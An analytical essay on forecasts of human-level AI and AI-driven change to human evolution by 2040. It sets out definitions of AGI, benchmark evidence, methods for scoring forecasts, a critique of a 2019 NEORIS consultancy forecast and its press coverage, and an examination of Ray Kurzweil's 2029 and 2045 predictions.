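# Forecasts that AI will transform human evolution by 2040: what they rest on and how to judge them

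## What a forecast of human-level AI says and how to test it

The consultancy NEORIS (2019) predicted an "AI-triggered transcendental shift on humanity's evolution" by 2040. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Human-level AI, commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be able to do what people can do intellectually. Academics, companies and professional forecasters have all estimated when it will arrive, and in 2026 their answers ranged from "it is already here" to the second half of the century.

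The NEORIS sentence makes three predictions: a machine reaches human level, people then use such machines widely enough to change society, and human evolution takes a different course. Any of these could come true without the others. A laboratory could build a human-level system and keep it on its own servers, and AI well below human level could change society a great deal. Evolution, in the biologist's sense of change in inherited traits across generations, is slower than either, and 2040 was only 21 years from the announcement, less than one human generation.

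Treating the three claims as one makes the forecast sound more likely than it is. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to human-level AI by 2040, 50% to a transformed society if that happens, and 10% to a change in human evolution if both happen. The chance of all three is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4%, even though the forecaster is quite confident about human-level AI.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, provides a three-stage scheme for describing AI capability and its social effects. "Capability existence" is the first time a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. "Operational deployment" comes when widely used products and workflows incorporate the ability. "Societal transformation onset" comes when AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects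 on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. Language models drafted most of the review's prose under the direction of the human researchers, who checked and revised it.

Computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast transformation, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The length of the gaps between the stages is uncertain. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Sarma and colleagues advise against assuming that the gaps will be as long as in the past, partly because a sufficiently capable AI could help with its own deployment. Their scheme has no stage for a change in human evolution, so that part of the NEORIS claim needs a separate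 test.

### What counts as human level

The strictest definition in common use comes from AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the same survey, AI Impacts asks separately about the full automation of labour, the point when every occupation could be automated. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that respondents' dates for the two are 56 years apart, even though machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. The researchers who ran the survey are unsure why the dates differ.

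Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level across a wide range of domains. This is a lower bar, because "most" is far easier to satisfy than "every" and there is no cost requirement. The definition is also vaguer, as they concede, since it doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many make up "most".

Even the same label can refer to different levels of ability. The RAND review uses "HLMI" in one place for machines that outperform people at every task. In another it uses the wording of an older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which requires only that the machine "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A system that matched the average worker in most professions, such as bookkeeping and translation, would meet the Müller and Bostrom definition but fall far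 short of the AI Impacts one.

Other forecasters use stricter or different standards. In one group of forecasting models, the target is AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually all mental work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divide intelligence into ten domains taken from the psychology of human testing and give each system a percentage score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 57%, with severe weakness in long-term memory. "Transformative AI", a term from the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition depends only on consequences, it belongs with the claims about society.

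A hypothetical timeline shows how the date depends on the definition. Suppose that in 2029 an AI does most paid computer work as well as an average professional, but at twice the price. If that work makes up most of the economy's value, the AI meets the RAND definition. It does not meet the Müller and Bostrom definition, because many professions involve lifting, fitting or nursing. By 2034 robots have caught up in most of those professions, which meets that definition too. HLMI in the AI Impacts sense arrives only in 2041, when machines can do the last remaining tasks and their price drops below a human wage. A forecast of "human-level AI by 2040" would be right under the first two definitions and wrong under the third.

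Measurement is a further difficulty, because two reasonable tests of economically valuable work can give very different results. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test of about 1,300 work tasks from 44 occupations, in nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of American output. Expert graders compared the AI's legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans with those of human professionals. Axios reported the result under the headline *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Five weeks later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published a test in which AI agents were given whole freelance projects in fields such as game development and data analysis. A panel of 40 judged whether a reasonable client would accept the work. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that the best agent passed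 on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved a great deal since, so neither result describes the present. The tests also differed in their tasks, since GDPval required well-specified documents and the freelance test required work that would satisfy a client.

### Where AI stood in December 2026

The machines were strongest in mathematics. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model released earlier in the autumn had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Solving an open problem is better evidence than a test score because the answer can't have leaked in advance. The page also lists a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. That is impressive too, but Sarma and colleagues point out that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and that the contributing mathematicians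 knew about neither the funding nor the access.

AI could also carry out very long software projects. An engineer at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, asked the company's Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. For eight days, the model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself as they wrote, tested and reviewed code. They produced a system that boots on a laptop and has its own disk and network drivers, windows and an installer. This is Anthropic's account, as relayed in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. thezvi reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the same model solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

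Robots lagged behind, but by less than before. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. On RoboDojo, a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from its predecessor's 27.6%. Robot performance matters for HLMI, which covers every task, but hardly at all for definitions limited to computer work.

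The gaps appeared in open-ended work. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Kelly Hong asked whether AI could do the research group's work and concluded that the best models handle well-defined tasks reliably but fail at more open-ended ones. Hong then tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from the office. None met the standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The group had found a related weakness in July, when models struggled to improve at a complicated board game through repeated play, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports the same limit in research on AI itself. It lists a lack of creativity and judgment among the agents' limitations, but says better training might supply both.

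Reliability is another problem, and perhaps as important to an employer. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test that requires figures from real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so someone would have to check its answers to the rest.

A result on ARC-AGI-3 also shows why parity with people on a test differs from human-level AI. The test puts a player into unfamiliar game worlds without instructions and measures how efficiently the player works out what to do. GPT-6 Astra beat the human benchmark for efficiency on 96% of the levels, and Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called that human parity. The software vendor MindStudio points out that OpenAI ran the model through an adapter that its older rivals had not used, and that ARC Prize warned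 against taking a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

Human-level AI had not arrived in the AI Impacts sense, because a single task that people still do better is enough to rule it out, and Epoch AI found several. The RAND definition is harder to apply. AI could do a large share of well-specified office work, but nobody had shown that this amounted to most of the work of value. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick uses a narrower definition, under which AGI is AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI on that basis, but says the definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which computer work is one task among many.

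Months earlier, a group of philosophers, linguists and computer and cognitive scientists had gone further, arguing in the journal *Nature* that AGI already existed, as EuroZprávy.cz's *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců* (2026) reported in February. They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth across fields, without requiring perfection, competence at every conceivable task, likeness to a human body or mind, or superhuman ability. Their best argument is that requiring expertise in every field would be inconsistent, because Einstein would have failed that test and nobody doubts that he had general intelligence. This is a fair point about the word "intelligence", but it is less relevant to predicting when machines could replace a workforce, because a workforce does contain an expert in every field.

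Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI when they expected AGI. It defined AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

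The 22.3% comes to 23 people. Even if the poll's sample were perfectly random, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, and there is no sign that it was random. More interestingly, respondents disagreed widely even though they had been given a definition. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* takes the split as a sign of continuing dispute over what AGI means, which must be part of the explanation. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who look at the same data under the same definition still reach very different conclusions, and the poll is consistent with that. Some respondents also gave an odd combination of answers. While 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 66% said that it existed or would within five years, so at least 18% must have said both.

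### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be judged right or wrong only if someone has written down what would count as each. Forecasters call this rule the resolution criteria. Good criteria specify an event, a date, and a source or judge to decide the outcome. "AI will inevitably reach human level" has none of these, and without a date it can come true but can never be proved wrong. Prediction platforms need criteria that a stranger can check, such as a list of tests to pass. Sarma and colleagues suspect, though, that this requirement narrows the definition of AGI and makes it look nearer on those platforms than in surveys with broader definitions.

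Once a forecast has a rule and a probability, the usual way to mark it is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose two people forecast whether the same clearly defined event will happen by the end of 2040. One calls it inevitable, which means a probability of 100%. The other says 60%.

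| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| "Inevitable" (100%) | (1 − 1)² = 0 | (1 − 0)² = 1 |
| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The bold forecaster wins by 0.16 if the event happens and loses by 0.64, four times as much, if it does not. If the true chance of the event is *q*, a forecaster who states probability *p* gets an average score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe. The two forecasters' average scores are equal when *q* = 0.8, so calling the event inevitable beats saying 60% only if its true chance is above 80%.

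Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 60% of the events they gave a 60% chance happened, and likewise at 10% or 90%. Calibration is necessary, but it isn't enough to make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That person's Brier score averages 0.21. A forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones in advance will get a lower, better score, which is why people who run forecasting contests look at both calibration and Brier scores.

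These tests reveal little from a single event. Suppose one forecaster says human-level AI by 2040 is inevitable, another gives it a 60% chance, and it arrives in 2039. The first forecast gave the event a probability of 100% and the second 60%, so an observer who initially found the two forecasters equally credible should now favour the first by only 5 to 3. If human-level AI had not arrived by 2040, the first forecast would have been refuted. The comparison also doesn't show how either forecaster chose the date or the probability. Someone may have picked 2040, for example, because it is a round number.

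Selection can make poor reasoning look good. If twenty commentators each name a different year from 2026 to 2045, and the event happens in one of those years, one of them will be exactly right whatever their methods, and will probably get the most attention. A sound forecast can also miss, since events given a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten. Judging the reasoning therefore requires checking its steps and whether the earlier events it implied happened on time. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues want forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones.

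### Five questions for every forecast

Forecasts of human-level AI differ so much in form that a single score would be unfair to most of them, but readers can ask the same five questions about each.

1. What exactly does it predict? The answer should give a stage (capability, deployment or transformation), a definition and a date. Missing dates are common even in respectable surveys. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 51% of AI researchers in one survey thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, but the question set no time limit, so nobody will ever be able to mark the answers.

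2. With what probability? Words such as "will" and "could" need turning into numbers. A single year needs care as well, because it often stands for the date by which the forecaster sees an even chance. "HLMI in 2042" in that sense leaves half the probability for later years or for never.

3. From what evidence? Sarma and colleagues rate the common signals for robustness, by which they mean consistency and independence rather than accuracy. Trends in computing power and in investment rate high, as does the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. The continuation of scaling laws, the observed regularities by which models improve with more computing and data, rates medium. Specific dates rate low, and so do forecasts of economic impact.

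4. By whom, and with what interest? NEORIS sold digital transformation to the kind of company its announcement addressed. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, noted that "Greg", apparently OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said AGI was here; OpenAI was selling the model. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told Fortune (2025) that AI businesses had made big investments that "have to pay off". An interest does not make a forecast false. It is a reason to ask for the working. Forecasts can also help to bring about what they predict: the chip industry adopted Moore's Law, at first a mere observation about the pace of progress, as a timetable, and firms that fell behind it expected to lose.

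5. With what record? For AGI itself nobody has one that commands agreement. Sarma and colleagues treat it as a single event that has not yet occurred, which leaves no resolved forecasts to check. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI in which those of experts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. A good record on short, well-specified questions is worth something, but it may not carry over to a question that is neither. AI researchers know the technology and mostly have no training in forecasting, practised forecasters have the opposite problem, and there is so far no empirical basis for deciding whose opinion should weigh more.

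## The 2019 NEORIS report and its claim about 2040

NEORIS was a Miami consultancy that large companies hired to modernise their computer systems and ways of working. On 21 May 2019 it issued a press release about its report, *Artificial Intelligence: Rethinking Humanity's Evolution*. Searches in English and Spanish do not find the report itself, so readers can judge the forecast only from the release and the coverage that followed. The report may have contained reasoning that the release left out.

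### What NEORIS predicted

NEORIS attached the year 2040 only to the "transcendental shift". Anthony DeLima, the firm's chief technology officer and head of digital transformation, mentioned human-level AI separately, without giving a date. He expected the effects on business to become most visible "in the next few decades", which could extend well past 2040.

The report's four themes were the merger of human and "synthetic" intelligence, the "superpowers" that drive economic and social revolutions, the risks of adopting AI, and the replacement of routine jobs, with the ethical concerns and social divide this brings. The firm probably used "evolution" to mean the merger. A person joined to a machine might loosely be a new kind of human, but that alone is not evolution in the biological sense.

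The forecast does badly on the five questions. NEORIS did not define the shift, so nobody can say what would count as it happening. DeLima called human-level AI inevitable, but the forecast gives no probability for the shift itself beyond the word "will". DeLima offered "research and current advancements" as evidence but did not name a study, a trend or a model. Surveys that asked AI researchers for dates already existed in 2019, but NEORIS cited none of them. It also did not point to any earlier forecast of its own that readers could check.

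NEORIS (2019) gave a more exact forecast in a July release about a new AI service. It put the global AI market at $71 billion by 2024, growing 26% a year, and credited the figures to a report from ResearchandMarkets. Like the 2040 claim, this forecast had no probability, but it had a quantity, a date and a source.

### What "human parity" meant

DeLima claims that "AI will inevitably either reach human-level intelligence or cause human parity". This is true if either half is true, so it is at least as likely as the more likely half. Its likelihood also depends heavily on what "human parity" means.

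If "parity" means human-level intelligence, DeLima made the same prediction twice. If it means equality between people, DeLima made a social forecast without saying in what respect they would be equal. AI researchers at the time used the term for a machine that scored as well as people on a particular test, and Microsoft had already announced parity in that sense twice. DeLima's prediction would then have been true before NEORIS published it, and would stay true if human-level AI never arrived. The verb "cause" fits this meaning poorly, since a machine would reach parity rather than cause it. DeLima may have meant that people would keep level with machines by merging with them, but that is a guess.

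Microsoft's first announcement was about speech recognition. Researchers in that field measure a transcript's error rate as the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. They had long cited 4% as the human error rate on recorded telephone calls, but Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, could trace that figure only to a "personal communication". To get a better number, Xiong's team added a standard set of test calls, without comment, to the work that Microsoft sent to a transcription company every week. One transcriber typed out each recording and a second corrected it.

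These professionals had an error rate of 5.9% on calls between strangers discussing a set topic and 11.3% on calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system had 5.8% and 11.0%. The margins are thin, and the result depends on how carefully the humans transcribe. Xiong and colleagues noted that earlier work on a different but similar set of calls had found error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% for extremely careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription.

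IBM researchers distrusted the figures for human performance and ran their own transcription. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they concluded that machines had not yet reached parity with humans on calls between strangers, and that parity on calls between friends and family was "a distant dream". Developers had trained their systems almost entirely on calls between strangers.

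The second announcement, in March 2018, was about translating Chinese news into English. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) had bilingual raters score translations one sentence at a time, using a slider from 0 to 100, for how accurately they conveyed the original meaning. They defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of the machine's translations and those of the human ones. They noted that parity in this sense doesn't mean that the machine is better or makes no errors, and that it doesn't automatically carry over to other languages or kinds of text.

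One weakness of the definition is that a small test makes parity easier to reach. Suppose judges compare human and machine translations in pairs and prefer the human one 55% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the split is 55–45. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time, so the machine counts as having reached parity. With 1,000 comparisons, the split is 550–450. Chance would produce one at least that uneven less than once in 500 tests, so the machine does not count as having reached parity, even though its translations are no worse than in the smaller test.

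Within months, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) retested the claim in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, using the translations Microsoft had released. They hired professional translators to compare the human and machine versions side by side and say which was better. Some judged how well each version expressed the meaning of the Chinese, while others saw only the English and judged its quality. The translators rated single sentences in random order and also whole articles.

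| What the translators judged | Choices for the human version, leaving out ties | Statistically significant preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 of 189 (46%) | No |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 of 178 (58%) | Yes, for the human |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 106 of 172 (62%) | Yes, for the human |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 99 of 143 (69%) | Yes, for the human |

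The first row agrees with Microsoft's result, even though the judges were professionals making a different kind of comparison. This suggests that the result in the second row was due more to showing the judges the whole article than to using better judges. One six-sentence article was about an app whose name the human translator always translated as "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translated it as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each might pass in a sentence on its own, but a reader of the article would think there were three apps. Microsoft's system translated one sentence at a time, so it had no way to keep the name consistent.

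The retest was small, with four translators judging meaning and four judging English, and they often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.13 to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Läubli and colleagues said their result did not imply an error by Microsoft, since they had asked a different question.

Machines have since passed the harder test in many languages. WMT, the annual machine translation conference, enters human translations in its contest alongside machine translations, and annotators mark the errors in both. The human version came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 and in none of the three in 2024, according to Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*. The 2025 contest used professional annotators and whole documents, many chosen for their difficulty. Human translations were in the winning group in only six of 15 language pairs, according to Kocmi,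 Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

Some of the human translations used for comparison were weak. In the 2023 Chinese–English contest, the human version came 12th of 16, and Kim and colleagues report that annotators found at least one error in 87% of its segments. Averages also conceal rare but serious mistakes. WMT (2025) warned that flaws in a fluent translation can be "hidden in the average", and Kocmi and colleagues found that the best systems still had trouble with non-standard writing and specialist terms. The choice of test matters as much as it did in 2018. In *North Small Translate* (2026), the Canadian AI company Cohere describes one widely used set of translation tests as mostly "solved" and the newest WMT set as significantly harder.

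### How the claim spread

Coverage of the NEORIS report in May 2019 did not mention the translation dispute, which was then less than a year old. MacTech, a site about Apple computers, reprinted the press release almost word for word. NEORIS had called its own thesis "compelling", and MacTech repeated the word without quotation marks, so it reads as the site's own opinion.

The Indian telecoms magazine Voice&Data kept it too, and made the forecast bolder. Its headline, *Artificial intelligence to reach human-level intelligence by 2040*, gives human-level AI a date that NEORIS had not given it, and the article ends by calling the thesis "findings". According to the article, the NEORIS report explained how human intelligence and technology would merge "in the next few decades" and make possible the next stage of evolution. If the article is right, the merger might come after 2040, which is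 hard to reconcile with a shift by that year.

A Latin American trade site for the security industry made the largest changes. Chaverra Agudelo's *Artificial Intelligence Will Generate Radical Change by 2040* reads like a translation from Spanish. It changes DeLima's title to chief financial officer and attributes to DeLima the prediction that AI will "cause parity among human beings", which, read literally, is a forecast of equality between people. It also moves the 2040 date inside DeLima's quotation, directly before the sentence about human-level intelligence. Finally, it presents a loose prediction as an accomplished fact by changing NEORIS's statement that AI "converts" manufacturing into an interactive business to a conclusion that AI "has turned" it into one.

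None of the three articles quoted an outside expert or explained how NEORIS had arrived at 2040. They should be counted as one source, although a reader of all three might think that several publications had looked into the forecast.

### The business predictions

The release also contained predictions for three industries, under a heading about "super-intelligence". In manufacturing, AI would let customers help design, engineer and produce goods. In finance, AI and blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, would make possible a new generation of personalised banking. Telecom networks would learn from corrections and make their own decisions in complex situations. None of these predictions would require super-intelligence in its usual sense of an intellect far beyond any human's.

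These three predictions are closer to everyday experience than a shift in evolution, and it should be possible to check them by now, but NEORIS wrote them in the present tense, with no numbers and no dates beyond the "next few decades". A shoe company that lets customers choose the colour of their laces has arguably made them participants in design, and companies offered choices like that long before 2019. The banking prediction combines two technologies, so if AI personalises banking and blockchain contributes nothing, NEORIS could reasonably call it a success and a critic could reasonably call it a failure.

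The telecom prediction comes closest to being testable, because people can check whether a network acts without an engineer's approval. As written, though, it could hardly turn out false, since a single network making a single decision of its own might satisfy it. To score it, someone would have to rewrite it in a form that could fail, such as "By the end of 2030, at least five of the ten largest mobile operators will let software reroute traffic after a fault without human approval, according to their annual reports."

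### A forecast from a firm with something to sell

NEORIS was selling AI before it published the forecast. In March 2018 it launched one product for processing documents and another for automating routine office work, and promised a rapid return on investment (The Standard CIO, 2018). Seven weeks after the 2040 announcement, it opened an AI practice called Augmented Intelligence, which DeLima also presented. The industries named in the release included financial services, manufacturing and telecoms, the same three as in the predictions. The practice offered machine learning, pattern matching and knowledge graphs, which are databases of how things relate to one another. These tools are useful to a bank, but they are far from merging human and synthetic intelligence.

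NEORIS continued to promote its services after the report. In a podcast interview, *How Hyper-Personalization Drives Digital Transformation with NEORIS Tech Leader Tony DeLima*, DeLima said that businesses often have to change or risk extinction. NEORIS (2023) ran a campaign under the slogan "AI x Human Power, redefining boundaries, transforming the world". The firm, now called EPAM NEORIS, says it had opened an AI hub in Madrid by April 2025.

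A forecast of enormous and inevitable change benefits a consultancy like NEORIS, because clients who believe it have a reason to hire help now. This is true of any consultancy that predicts demand for its own services. DeLima may well have believed the forecast, but the firm had a reason to publish it either way.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a forecaster's motives can matter. Suppose a reader thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening, and then a disinterested expert predicts it. If such experts predict 80% of the events that happen and 20% of those that don't, the reader should raise the estimate to 80%. Now suppose the prediction comes from a vendor, who would have made it in 90% of cases where the event happens and 80% of cases where it doesn't. The reader should then raise the estimate only to about 53%. The vendor's prediction is almost no evidence for the event,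 but it gives no reason to go below 50%. If NEORIS had published a model or data, readers could have checked those, and the firm's motives would have mattered much less.

People with no consultancy to promote made similar forecasts. In June 2019 Roberto Saracco, co-chair of an initiative at the engineering professional body IEEE, expected the next two decades to lead to machines as "smart" as humans. *Augmented Machines and Augmented Humans Converging on Transhumanism* (Saracco, 2019) at least started from a trend, the growth in what machines can do over 250 years and its acceleration in the last 50. Inferring human-level intelligence from that trend is a big step, since machines could improve for centuries without reaching it, but readers can see the inference and disagree with it.

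The language about evolution was not new either. Eighteen months before the NEORIS announcement, an article in The Next Web (2017) called AI "the biggest shift in human evolution since the dawn of time" and predicted that people would integrate it into their own thinking. The idea that people will merge with AI probably comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had been predicting it for years and, unlike NEORIS, gave dates and an argument for them.

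## Ray Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil built early reading machines, music synthesisers and speech-recognition software, and later became a principal researcher at Google. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He expects the Singularity around 2045, when people who have merged with AI will have minds millions of times more powerful than today's. He first published the 2029 date in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and has never changed it.

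In its looser version, the 2029 forecast is that an AI will pass a text-based test, which would not show that it could do nursing or plumbing. There is also a stricter version. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical chapter on Kurzweil's ideas, quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", which is close to HLMI without the condition on cost.

### The argument

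The argument starts from what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each stage of an evolutionary process produces the tools for the next, so the process speeds up. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Engineers use existing computers to design better ones, and better computers attract more money, which speeds up development further. When one way of building computers reaches its limits, another takes over.

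Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century, showing how much computing $1,000 bought. That amount doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend began with mechanical calculators and continued through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to the microchip. He therefore expected it to continue after transistors stopped shrinking, which he thought would happen by 2019.

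*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book of the same year, puts the law into equations. *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and *W* is the knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, *V* = *c*₁*W*, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power, d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*. Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, whose solution is exponential growth. He then assumes that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially.

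The second assumption is the doubtful one. It means that doubling computing power always doubles the rate at which knowledge grows, however much engineers already know. If the easy discoveries come first, growth could be much slower. For example, if d*W*/d*t* = √*W*, knowledge grows only as the square of time. The appendix includes several faster growth laws, some of which make knowledge infinite at a finite date, but no slower one.

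Kurzweil next estimates how much computing the brain does. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he scales up from small regions that engineers had imitated. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina detects edges and movements ten million times a second and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that piece of retina, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Scaling up a model of how people locate sounds also gives about 10¹⁴, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum gives about 10¹⁵. Kurzweil adds a safety margin and settles on 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

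Kurzweil takes the agreement between these three estimates as support for them. But all three assume that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing, per gram or per neuron, as the part that researchers imitated. If the regions that do the reasoning need far more, all three estimates are too low.

### Where the lines cross

The appendix fits a curve to the twentieth-century machines. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

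*S* = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain, *S* must equal 10¹⁶, so 6 × 3.4^*x* − 11 = 16, where *x* is the number of centuries since 1900. Then 3.4^*x* = 4.5 and *x* = log 4.5 / log 3.4 = 1.229, which gives a date of 2022.9. Kurzweil rounds this to 2023. The main text of the same book also gives 2025, from a chart, and about 2020 if people use specialised chips and the idle time of other computers on the internet.

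Kurzweil expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware, which moves the date from 2020 to roughly 2029. He thought the software would come from copying the brain. Scanners were improving fast, so he expected researchers to work out how each brain region operates and rebuild it in a computer.

The 2045 date rests on a bigger comparison, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs. Kurzweil estimates that ten billion human brains together make 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing, so each year's new machines will match all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, which would make each year's new machines a billion times as powerful as all those brains. He calls this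 point the Singularity.

AI Impacts finds it unclear why the threshold should be a billion, or why matching the whole of humanity in the 2030s would not be disruptive enough. A threshold of a million would make the date about seven years earlier on Kurzweil's own curve. That curve also reaches 10²⁶ in 2049 rather than the mid-2040s. So 2045 is a judgement about how much computing would change everything, and the arithmetic adds little support.

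### Whether the hardware trend held

Computing has become far cheaper, but by less than Kurzweil predicted. He told Science Friday that a dollar now buys 135 billion calculations per second, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. He had projected 10¹⁶ for $1,000 in 2023, about 74 times as much. At the pace he now reports, a doubling every 16 months, closing that gap would take about eight more years.

His 2024 book, however, estimates the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ operations per second instead of 10¹⁶, and hardware reached that lower figure roughly on time. The lower figure isn't arbitrary, since Moravec had arrived at it decades earlier. Still, hardware fell short of the original figure by a factor of 74, and Kurzweil then lowered the figure by a factor of 100, so it would be generous to count this as a successful prediction.

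The predicted acceleration also did not occur. On the 2005 curve, the doubling time should have shrunk to about 11 months by 2023. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years for AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025. Its earlier study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found a doubling time of 2.46 years for graphics processors in general, the type of chip on which most AI runs, and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Kurzweil's chart follows the best machine available at each date, which may explain part of the difference. The measured rate also depends on what counts as a calculation. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises a popular measure that shows almost twice the progress because it mixes 16-bit arithmetic with much cruder 4-bit arithmetic.

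Dan Luu, who reviewed the track records of well-known futurists, thinks the acceleration Kurzweil described was never well supported. One of Kurzweil's curves joined a series of points for silicon chips to a single, much older point from before silicon, and much of the upward bend came from that point. According to Luu, chip engineers already expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and undergraduate courses taught this. Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and paid little attention to what was producing it. He also expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon, but they have not.

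The slower pace undermines one of Kurzweil's most reassuring claims. He argued in 2005 that the brain estimate needn't be accurate, because even if it were too low by a factor of 1,000, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. His formula gives a similar delay, with $1,000 buying 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2031.5, 8.6 years after it buys 10¹⁶. But a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, and the delay is that short only if the doublings keep getting faster.

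| If the brain estimate is too low by a factor of | Kurzweil's delay (2005) | Delay if computing doubles every 16 months | Delay if it doubles every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 8 years | 13 years | 17 years |
| 1 million | about 15 years | 27 years | 34 years |
| 1 billion | about 21 years | 40 years | 51 years |

An error by a factor of 1,000 is quite possible. Kurzweil himself estimated that simulating a brain neuron by neuron would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, though he thought this was necessary only for copying a particular person's mind.

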